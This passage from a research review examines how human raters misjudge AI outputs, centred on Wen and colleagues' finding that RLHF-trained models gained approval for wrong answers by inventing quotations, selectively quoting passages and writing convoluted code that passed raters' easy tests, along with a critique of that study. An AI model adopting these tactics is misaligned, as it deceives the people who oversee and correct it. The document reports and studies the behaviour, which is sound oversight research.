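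In Michael and colleagues' consultancy sessions, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time, even though the judges were mostly experienced debaters and learned the correct answer after every session. Skill did matter in debates, where the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, but a skilled judge in a debate can compare two sides.

Knowing the subject seems to help somewhat. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. These are gaps between AI and human persuaders, so they don't measure how much less the better-informed people changed their minds overall.

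The strongest support for the objection comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where people who were confident of the truth were harder to persuade of a falsehood. Experts are likely to have that confidence in their own field more often than non-experts, and for better reasons.

But resisting advice is useful only if experts can tell good advice from bad. The teaching experts in *EduPanel* mostly kept to their own ratings, whether the AI judge was right or wrong. Experts who treated critiques the same way would make few false downgrades, but they would also miss real flaws that the critic found.

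None of the consultancy or fact-checking experiments tested specialists on questions from their own field. Researchers could measure how easily critiques mislead specialists by adding a false critique to each output in a control set of sound outputs, similar to METR's accepted patches.

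## Three- and ten-minute judgments measured against reference answers

The fact-checkers in the last section made mistakes when they trusted an AI report about the sentence they were checking. An answer can also include its own persuasive argument, and a model that learns from human approval may learn to write more persuasive ones. To test this, Wen and colleagues had people judge outputs from the same models before and after RLHF. They had a reference answer for every output, so they could count how often people approved a wrong output. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text and ten minutes to judge a program.

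### Two tasks with known answers

The texts came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. For each question, three to five readers without a time limit had determined the right answer. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the wrong option with the most votes. The model chose one of the two and wrote an argument for it. Raters saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, then decided which answer was right.

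The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,700 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a rater could read about a fifth of a passage in three minutes, so raters had to search for the relevant part or rely on the argument.

The programs were solutions to problems from APPS, a set of difficult coding tasks. A program counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests for its problem. Raters could write their own tests and run the program on them.

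For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and kept 35 after a trial round. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten. They dropped people who were inaccurate or careless, especially those who always accepted the model's arguments. The remaining raters were probably more careful than many people whose ratings shape AI models. Wen and colleagues say these ratings often come from anonymous, untrained users who spend as little as a minute on each.

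Raters gave their confidence in the output on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and only a figure above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts. For programs, answering "unsure" earned $2, while leaning 75% towards a verdict earned $4 if it was right and $2 if it was wrong, so a 75% guess never earned less than "unsure". The researchers set the payments this way to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn that the confidence figures are not true probabilities.

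### Three training rewards

Both starting models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 to imitate the answers and arguments from an earlier debate experiment at New York University. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder to imitate the reference solutions in APPS. They then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards.

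- **Task-specific reward, for answers:** a reward model that predicts how people judged answers and arguments in Khan and colleagues' debate study. Those judges had no time limit.
- **General reward, for answers:** a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' responses.
- **Program reward:** the check described earlier, which gives full marks to any program that passes the two easiest tests.

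### More approval, mostly for wrong outputs

RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three set-ups, but raters approved more of the outputs.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

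With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The researchers picked 200 questions, half that both versions got right and half that both got wrong, and added 50 on which the versions differed. Each false positive rate is therefore based on at most about 100 questions. If the ratings are independent, the standard error of each rise is at least 7 points, so the true rise for programs could be from about 5 to 32 points.

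The error rate went up for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% with the program reward, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result.

The published figures also show roughly where the extra approval went. Approving a wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a correct one raises approval and lowers the error rate. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, and assume that training leaves it unchanged. If approval rises by ΔA and the error rate by ΔE, then

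change in approval of wrong outputs = (ΔA + ΔE) / 2(1 − c)

change in approval of correct outputs = (ΔA − ΔE) / 2c

For programs, ΔA and ΔE are almost equal (14.3 and 14.4 points), so whatever the value of c, raters approved correct programs about as often as before, and nearly all the extra approval went to wrong ones. The reading model was right about half the time. With c at one half, approval under the general reward rose by about 17 points for wrong answers and 2 points for correct ones. Under the task-specific reward, approval rose by about 22 points for wrong answers and fell by about 10 for correct ones.

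Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. They had people judge outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the three imperfect rewards, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the large increases seen with those rewards.

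### How wrong outputs got past raters

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence became more believable. One question asked what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The initial model argued for the wrong answer in general terms, while the trained model made up quotations that named researchers and gave figures for economic benefits in Britain, the United States and Australia. A rater agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

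In other cases, the model quoted real text selectively. Raters had to decide whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in one story, were robots or aliens. The initial model wrongly answered that they were aliens, and a rater saw that the quotation it gave was irrelevant. The trained model gave the same wrong answer but quoted passages that seemed to support it, and the rater was satisfied.

The initial model's arguments sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their reasoning errors were less obvious.

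The trained programs got past raters in a different way. One program passed all four tests that a rater wrote, and the rater was 100% confident that it was correct. It passed only 26.8% of the full set of official tests. It would have passed all of four randomly chosen official tests about 0.5% of the time, so the rater's tests were clearly much easier.

Raters also found the trained model's programs harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. For one problem, the initial model's program passed 58.1% of the tests and the trained model's only 32.6%. A rater spotted a missing condition in the initial version by reading it. The trained version was too tangled to check that way, so the rater wrote three tests, and the program passed them all.

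Another problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The initial program looked up what the previous two customers had paid, even when there were no previous customers. Raters often look for this kind of mistake first, and they caught it. The trained program was also wrong, but it didn't make this mistake, and it passed all five of the rater's tests.

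### Passages that the models did not see

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment but ended up disputing it. For their critique, published by ICLR Blogposts in 2026, they used the original code to rerun the training for the reading task with the general reward. As Wen and colleagues had found, the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. But their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the initial model that Wen and colleagues had released answered B to 88.5% of questions.

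Chandna and colleagues traced this to two features of the code.

The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the model. Llama 2 can process about 4,096. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the cut passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. It judged the information insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. Its judgment is probably a fair guide, because it picked the right answer at least 92% of the time when given the full passages.

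The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could not tell an invented quotation from a real one. If a model cannot find the answer and its scorer cannot check it, the model can raise its score by picking an option and defending it well.

Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither feature. They are right about the cut passages. For the reward models, an appendix table lists the inputs, which do not include the passage, but a reader could easily miss this.

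Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training, this time giving both the model and the reward model the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts, and revised the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer. Accuracy now rose along with reward, from 36% to 70%. These figures probably overstate the gain, because 36% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Elsewhere, they report an accuracy of 49% before training and 72% after it, which is still a far larger gain than the original training achieved.

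The three changes happened together, so Chandna and colleagues ran a further test with the new model and prompts but with the passages cut or missing again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the full passages produced most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even without the full passages, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original pattern. The new model or prompts must have mattered too, but the researchers did not test which.

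Chandna and colleagues define the pattern as rising reward with falling accuracy, but a model can mislead people without becoming less accurate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, correctness barely changed while approval rose, because the arguments became more convincing. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could also gain approval this way. Only human ratings could show whether the rerun models did, and Chandna and colleagues collected none.

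Wen and colleagues' perfect-reward control also complicates the critique. Rewarding the reading model only for correct answers improved its accuracy. If that run used the same cut passages, the model could still learn something about correctness, perhaps from the questions that remained answerable or from the wording of the options.

### What each side leaves standing

Wen's team responded in a version of the critique called *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they left the passage out on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long text. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on full texts. They point out that they never told a model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception.

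This explains why a reward model might be poorly informed, but such a model doesn't closely imitate the human raters. A hurried rater has the passage and can search it for a suspicious quotation. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward could not see the whole story either, but they had no time limit, and software marked which quotations were genuine. A reward model with neither the passage nor the marks has less information than either group. A reader's comment on the same page also objects that the paper presented its training as ordinary practice and that others have cited it that way.

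The dispute over the models' training does not change the fact that people misjudged the outputs. Raters had the full passage and up to three minutes, and they approved 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers. They also approved 30% to 47% of the initial models' wrong outputs.

The cause of the increase is much less certain. The reading result also may not hold for RLHF in which both the model and its scorer have the text. Chandna and colleagues give good reason to expect a smaller effect or no effect there, but they tested only one of the three set-ups.

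The programming result is more robust because the reward came from running tests on each program, although only two easy ones. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun this part of the experiment.

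They also say that incentives to mislead people have appeared in practice, in systems trained on feedback from users.

### The same outputs with more time

Time pressure could have caused many of these mistakes. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model. On programs, they spent an average of 540 seconds on the initial model's outputs and 558 on the trained model's, out of 600 available. They also wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained model's programs, but still made more mistakes judging them.

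So raters did not become careless with the trained model. But we can't infer much from the extra 18 seconds about whether more time would help, because tangled programs take longer to judge and are also easier to misjudge. To measure the effect of time, researchers have to assign raters different amounts of it.

Neither Wen and colleagues nor their critics had anyone judge the same outputs again with more time. The untimed readers who settled the QuALITY answers are no substitute, because they chose among four options without seeing an AI's argument, and the reference answer combined several people's judgments. A rater who disagrees with the reference answer may have had too little time, been misled by the argument, or made a mistake that a group would have corrected.

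The missing experiment could go as follows.

1. Take correct and wrong outputs from both versions of the model, including wrong ones that raters approved under the original limits.
2. Assign new raters at random to the original limit or to a much longer one, such as 30 minutes for a passage and an hour for a program.
3. Require raters with the longer limit to read the whole passage or test the program thoroughly before giving a verdict. People who may take as long as they like often stop early, as the summary labelers did after about six minutes.
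4. Compare how often each group approves wrong outputs and rejects correct ones.

Suppose more time lowered the false positive rates under the task-specific reward from 41% to 15% before training and from 65% to 17% after it. Haste would then explain most of the misjudgments, and training would have made errors harder to notice only for people judging quickly. If the rates fell only to 30% and 55%, the trained model's answers would still mislead people who had studied the text.

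More time would probably help raters catch some flaws more than others. A rater with enough time can search a passage and discover that a quotation attributed to it was invented, but running ten more tests as easy as the first four may not expose a faulty program. The contractors who reviewed code for about 50 minutes still missed many planted bugs.

### Experiments that vary the time

The largest experiment to vary judging time on the same AI outputs used images. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) asked more than 50,000 people to distinguish 450 AI-generated images from 149 real photographs, and randomised how long each image stayed on the screen. They had chosen the AI images from over 3,000, keeping those that did not look fake at first glance.

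| Viewing time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% |
| 20 seconds | 82% |

Extra time helped, but each increase helped less. The share of images that people misjudged more often than not fell from 43% to 17% with longer viewing, and removing the time limit did not reduce it further. Most people misjudged some images only when they had to hurry, but misjudged others even without a time limit. The same may be true of outputs that pass a quick human check, though spotting a fake photograph is a different task from checking an argument or a program.

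The benefit of more time is hard to establish without randomly assigning how long people get. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people sorted real and AI-generated pictures at their own pace. Overall accuracy was only about 54%, and slower answers were more accurate. But people who took longer may already have been more careful or more interested in the task.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) studied wrong advice more directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their main experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. Some were under pressure from a timer to finish each puzzle, and some also saw an AI recommendation before they decided. People overrelied on the recommendation more often when they had the timer. If wrong arguments work like wrong recommendations, raters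 with three minutes will accept more wrong arguments than raters without such a limit.

Swaroop and colleagues think the AI's recommendation acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little when they are short of time. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) used time to counter this anchoring. Swaroop and colleagues summarise it as finding that people with more time relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI. They also describe a less encouraging study of clinical annotation, in which people spent longer on cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong but were still less accurate on them.

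Research on written AI answers has not yet isolated the effect of time. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether a chatbot's answers to 15 questions were right, and the researchers varied the answers' correctness and length. Longer answers took longer to read, so the experiment could not separate the effects of length and time, and the researchers suggest time limits for future studies. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time evaluated information better than those who had to rush, but those who could use a chatbot throughout did not all see the same outputs. Among people with enough time, those with a chatbot throughout scored 34.0% on judging whether sources were trustworthy, compared with 44.3% for those with no chatbot.

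Raters who have worked under a time limit may not slow down when it is lifted. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off between five-minute blocks. People who had experienced the time pressure behaved much the same after it ended. Researchers who want outputs judged again with more time should therefore recruit new raters.

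## Crowd raters and experts on confident but wrong answers

Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers once the arguments for them had become more believable. A confident tone can also make an answer believable. In an earlier experiment, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write in cautious and authoritative tones. They also checked outputs carefully themselves and compared the errors they found with those that crowd workers reported.

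### Cautious and authoritative answers

Five models answered how-to questions, summarised news articles and wrote product descriptions, producing 1,500 outputs. Most requests came with a hidden instruction to write cautiously, authoritatively, in simple language or in complex language. One group of crowd workers rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group marked which of seven kinds of error each output contained, and a third rated how assertive and how complex it was.

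Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs for each kind of error and called their own labels "expert" (their quotation marks). They acknowledge that these labels are not strictly unbiased. They are AI researchers, not specialists in the subjects of the outputs, so the comparison measures careful checking more than specialist knowledge.

The table shows how often each group found two kinds of error, excluding responses in which the model refused to answer. An inconsistency is a misstatement of something in the request, such as the article the model had to summarise.

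| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowd | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found more factual errors in the authoritative outputs than in the cautious ones, while the crowd workers found fewer. Even if every factual error the crowd workers reported was real, they caught only about one in eleven of the errors in authoritative outputs and just over half of those in cautious outputs.

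The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers' figures come from only about 50 to 60 outputs for each instruction. The gap in factual errors was 17 percentage points wider for authoritative outputs than for cautious ones, with a standard error of about 8 points.

The instructions also changed the content of the outputs. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model instructed to be cautious wrote that it didn't know much about it and described ordinary gin instead. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would need to compare two versions of an answer that contain the same false claim and differ only in how confidently they state it. But Hosking and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped outputs by how assertive people thought they were. Crowd workers reported fewer errors as assertiveness increased.

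Complex language did not have the same effect. The crowd reported about as many factual errors in complex outputs as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer.

Assertive outputs also earned higher overall ratings (correlation 0.68). In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such ratings could therefore learn to favour a confident tone and give little weight to accuracy. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in other ways.

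### ChatGPT's answers to programmers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Two of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer, official documentation and tutorials.

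They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. In over half of the incorrect ones, ChatGPT had misunderstood the question or a concept in it. Faulty code rarely had syntax errors, which a computer would report immediately. More often it used the wrong logic or called a function that didn't exist or didn't do what ChatGPT claimed.

Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, all but one of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones without knowing which was which. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Participants could search the web and run code, but could not look up the questions on Stack Overflow or enter them into ChatGPT.

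The participants failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so if participants had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. With so few judgments, the difference between 63% and 77% could be due to chance. On average, participants still rated the human answers as more correct than ChatGPT's, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.2.

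Seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough explanations had made wrong answers look right. The researchers also analyzed 2,000 pairs of answers and found that ChatGPT's answers used more words associated with confidence and influence, while human programmers' answers warned more often about side effects. Some of ChatGPT's answers included the assurance "this will certainly fix it."

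Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current systems. Their findings about raters may be less dated.

### What else changes with the rater

A programmer who knows a software library may recognise an invented function on sight, while someone else would have to look it up and might not think to. Experts also routinely check for errors, such as by testing code with an empty list or comparing a dose with the patient's weight.

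In both studies, however, the more careful raters had other advantages. Kabir and colleagues' labelling took 216 hours, or about 25 minutes per answer, including the time spent agreeing on definitions. The participants had 20 minutes in total and got through about five questions, or roughly two minutes per answer. They also were not told which of the two answers was written by a human, whereas the labellers knew which was the accepted answer.

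Six participants blamed their lack of expertise for the errors they missed, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between missing errors and how well people said they knew the topic. With 12 people, they would have detected only a strong relation.

Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers 60p to check two outputs for errors. Median earnings of over £13 an hour imply that workers typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. The researchers told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google but paid them the same whether they did or not.

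The way Hosking and colleagues combined the ratings probably also made the crowd look worse. In their first experiment, which the second largely followed, they took the most common of four verdicts on each output. If each worker has a 30% chance of noticing an error, the combined verdict records it only about 22% of the time, counting ties as half. This doesn't affect a single careful reader, whose verdict isn't combined with others.

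Crowd workers' general impression of an output also affects which errors they report. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response that belonged to a different request. Workers rightly called it irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, examples and training, none of which would require hiring specialists, could partly correct this.

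Crowd workers and experts can also apply different standards. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher ratings for empathy than experts did. One explanation in the paper is that the workers had no training in the definitions the experts used.

To measure the effect of expertise alone, researchers could give experts and non-experts the same outputs, pay, instructions and time limit.

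### Missed errors and different tastes

If a doctor rates a chatbot's answer low and a patient rates it high, the patient may have missed a dangerous dose, or both may have noticed that the answer is blunt and only the doctor minds. Researchers cannot tell which happened from overall ratings alone, so they also need to ask both people about specific errors.

| Who reports the flaw | Likely reason for the expert's lower rating |
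|---|---|
| Only the expert | The non-expert missed an error, if the flaw is real |
| Both | They disagree about how much it matters |
| Neither | They have different tastes, or the form did not ask about the flaw |

Raters should give an overall rating before they check for errors. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores from workers who had already checked an output for errors followed those errors more closely than scores from people who had only rated quality. After a non-expert has done both, researchers could show them the flaw and ask whether it changes their rating, because they may have missed something they wouldn't have cared about.

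In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked raters about both specific behaviours and overall quality. They had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, acting as a friend, as a therapist or with no assigned role. One of the behaviours was endorsement, which includes agreeing with the writer's account of what caused a problem or who behaved badly. Two raters with clinical training and 94 members of the public judged the replies using versions of the same checklist.

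When both trained raters marked a form of endorsement as present, a majority of lay raters agreed in only 18 of 30 cases (60%, with a 95% range of 42% to 75%). When both marked it as absent, the lay majority wrongly marked it as present 14% of the time. Replies written as a friend contained more endorsement than those written as a therapist, but lay raters found them about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4).

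The lay raters' checklist included endorsement, so many of them probably missed it, though some may have understood the definition differently. But endorsement isn't always a flaw, because a person who has been treated unfairly may benefit from hearing someone agree. The trained raters filled in only the checklist, so the study cannot show whether they would have found the friendly replies less helpful.

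Comparisons between crowd raters and experts are harder to interpret when the two groups answer different questions. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers advice on problems such as a partner tracking someone's phone. Participants rated how confident they would feel about following each answer and how difficult it would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts had called perfect and the rest. Participants may have missed flaws in the other answers, or those answers may have been just as easy to follow.

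With fiction, a gap between expert and general readers is more likely to be a matter of taste, because there is no factual error to miss. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers compared passages by human writers and AI models. When the models were given only a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers judged the AI passages better written.

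In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the gap between experts and general readers nearly disappeared when researchers trained a model further on books by the author it was imitating. When the model worked from a prompt, experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time and general readers about 44%. After the extra training, those figures fell to about 38% and 31%. The training may have removed the clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognise AI text. If so, experts also respond strongly to surface features, though not the same ones as other readers.

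### When experts approve and others object

Non-experts can be too strict as well as too lenient. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people judged medical advice from a chatbot. When the advice was accurate, between 3.5% and 29.6% of them disagreed that it was, with the most disagreement over advice about a child with a high fever. However, 27% accepted inaccurate advice about chest pain.

The five-step test would count mistaken rejections of this kind as reward-model errors. To find out how many rejected outputs were sound, researchers would have to send a sample of them to experts too.

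More experience doesn't always make a rater stricter. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, had three doctors judge answers from GPT-3.5, the 2023 version of ChatGPT, to 70 medication questions sent to a German hospital's drug information centre.

| Doctor's experience | Answers with a reported factual error |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 45.7% |
| 4 years | 32.9% |
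| 23 years | 55.7% |

The doctor with four years' experience therefore found no factual error in at least nine answers that the doctor with one year's experience had faulted. With only one doctor at each level, these differences may reflect how strict each doctor was more than how experienced.

Experts and non-experts sometimes both prefer AI answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated AI answers more highly than answers written by therapists. They found the AI answers clearer, more encouraging and more respectful. Those are mostly qualities of presentation, which people can judge without knowing whether the advice would work.

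### How often experts agree

Researchers often report agreement as kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Raw agreement can mislead when most answers deserve the same verdict. Two doctors who each reject 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that physicians had high raw agreement but lower chance-corrected agreement on models that were usually wrong.

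In Chi and colleagues' study, kappa between the two trained raters was 0.80 for soothing the writer but only 0.40 for endorsement, which lay raters often missed. The lay raters' 60% detection rate covers only cases where both trained raters marked endorsement, so it leaves out the disputed ones. Agreement on writing quality was 0.41 among the readers trained in creative writing and 0.08 among general readers.

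Agreement can improve when experts discuss their definitions. Agreement between Kabir and colleagues' two labellers, on a similar measure, rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after several rounds of discussion and revision. But raters who adopt the same mistaken rule will also agree, so higher agreement does not guarantee more accurate labels. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that in subjective evaluation, some disagreement between experts is part of what researchers should be studying. If so, having experts discuss their labels until they agree could hide a real difference of opinion.

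Disagreement limits what a single expert's verdict can prove. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them picked the same report only 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each expert independently has the same chance *p* of choosing it. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

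*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.58

If experts do better than guessing, each picks the better report 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7). A non-expert who always picked the better report would therefore disagree with a given expert 30% of the time. A majority of five such experts would be right about 84% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but less often if they shared a preference for confident writing.

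## Experts whose verdict changed after more work

An expert who reads a research proposal has to guess whether it will work, and one who reads a difficult proof may take some steps on trust. Experts approved AI-written proposals and proofs this way in 2024–2026, and some of their approval did not last after people carried out the proposals or rechecked the proofs.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

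In an earlier study, researchers who work on language models scored AI-written research ideas higher than ideas written by other researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out 43 of those ideas, 24 written by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 by researchers. Most of the ideas were new ways of prompting a language model.

The 43 participants were experienced researchers. They chose topics they knew, and Si and colleagues gave each of them a randomly chosen human or AI idea on one of those topics without saying where it came from. Participants could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and submitted their code and a short paper. A new group of 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the results, also without knowing whether a human or an AI had written the idea. They spent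 an average of about 52 minutes on each review.

The table shows the average scores, from 1 to 10, before and after the ideas were tried.

| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas | Extra fall of AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

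The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas on all four measures and finished behind on all four. Their scores fell more than the human ideas' scores did, and this difference is statistically significant on every measure. The final gap is not significant on any measure if each idea counts once. If each review counts separately, the human ideas are significantly ahead on excitement, effectiveness and overall score, but that analysis wrongly treats four or five reviews of the same project as independent evidence.

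The study gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better. The AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, by an amount equal to the original lead plus the final deficit (1.25 + 0.59 for excitement), so this difference is easier to detect than the deficit alone.

### Why the human ideas matter

Si and colleagues tested human ideas as well as AI ideas, which makes it easier to interpret the fall in the AI ideas' overall score from 5.38 to 3.41. Reviewers may be stricter with a finished paper than with a proposal, and regression to the mean could lower any score that luck had raised. Both effects would also apply to the human ideas, whose overall score fell by 0.63. That drop is a rough measure of how much the AI ideas' score would have fallen anyway.

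The correction formula, D = f + q·(s − f), shows what this kind of control can remove (q is the share of flawed outputs, and s and f are the chances of downgrading a flawed and a sound one). For AI and human outputs judged under the same conditions, the first f cancels:

D<sub>AI</sub> − D<sub>human</sub> = (q<sub>AI</sub> − q<sub>human</sub>)·(s − f)

Unlike a plain re-rating, this comparison also allows for false downgrades that the second review itself causes, because they affect both sets of outputs.

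For example, suppose 10% of AI outputs and 4% of human ones are flawed, s is 0.7 and f is 0.1. Reviewers downgrade 16% of the AI outputs and 12.4% of the human ones. Dividing the difference of 3.6 percentage points by s − f, which is 0.6, gives 6 points, the true difference in flaw rates.

This works only if s and f are the same for both sets. If 4% of the AI outputs were flawed too, but reviewers wrongly downgraded 14% of the sound ones because they disliked the style, they would downgrade 16.2% of the AI outputs, almost the same result even though both sets had the same share of flawed outputs. Si and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding where the ideas came from, and people wrote the final papers in both groups.

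Participants spent an average of 94 hours on AI ideas and 113 on human ones, so less effort may explain part of the larger fall in ratings for AI ideas. But reviewers rated code quality the same in both groups and found the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas.

The AI agent also proposed studies that were too expensive. Participants replaced the human evaluation in six of its ideas with automatic scoring, but did this for none of the human ideas. A reviewer of one such proposal had thought an analysis with native speakers "could be a major contribution of this work". The participant used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the main conclusions.

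### A forecast compared with a result

The first reviewers often said that their approval depended on the experiments going well. One wrote of an AI idea that it was "entirely possible that the proposed method is ineffective". The second reviewers could see whether the method worked. They marked down an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did not clearly improve on a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, poorly chosen metrics and high computing requirements, which the first reviewers had rarely mentioned.

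This differs from the five-step test, in which people judge the same output twice. The second reviewers saw a paper, code and results, so their lower scores reflect both flaws that the first reviewers could have found in the proposal and facts that nobody knew yet. To separate the two, researchers could give new experts several hours to study the original proposal and see how much of the drop appears before anyone runs an experiment.

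Si and colleagues used an existing model and did not train it on reviewers' scores, so their study does not show that training taught the model to write overrated ideas. They found that scores before and after the experiments were mostly only weakly correlated, and that for AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. A reward model trained to predict the first reviewers' excitement scores might therefore give high scores to ideas that disappoint in practice. Si and colleagues suggest training such models on the results of past experiments.

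### First verdicts on ten proofs

A mathematical proof needs no experiment, so experts can judge the same text again. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, which poses ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had answered all ten but kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. Two of the problems were less new than intended. Scientific American reports that a proof nearly identical to that of the ninth already existed, and that an archived copy of one organiser's website contained a sketch of a proof for the first.

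In the organisers' own tests, AI models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American. The organisers then published their own solutions with comments. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that they did not grade the solutions others sent in. The verdicts on those come from the companies that took part, the experts they consulted and public discussion.

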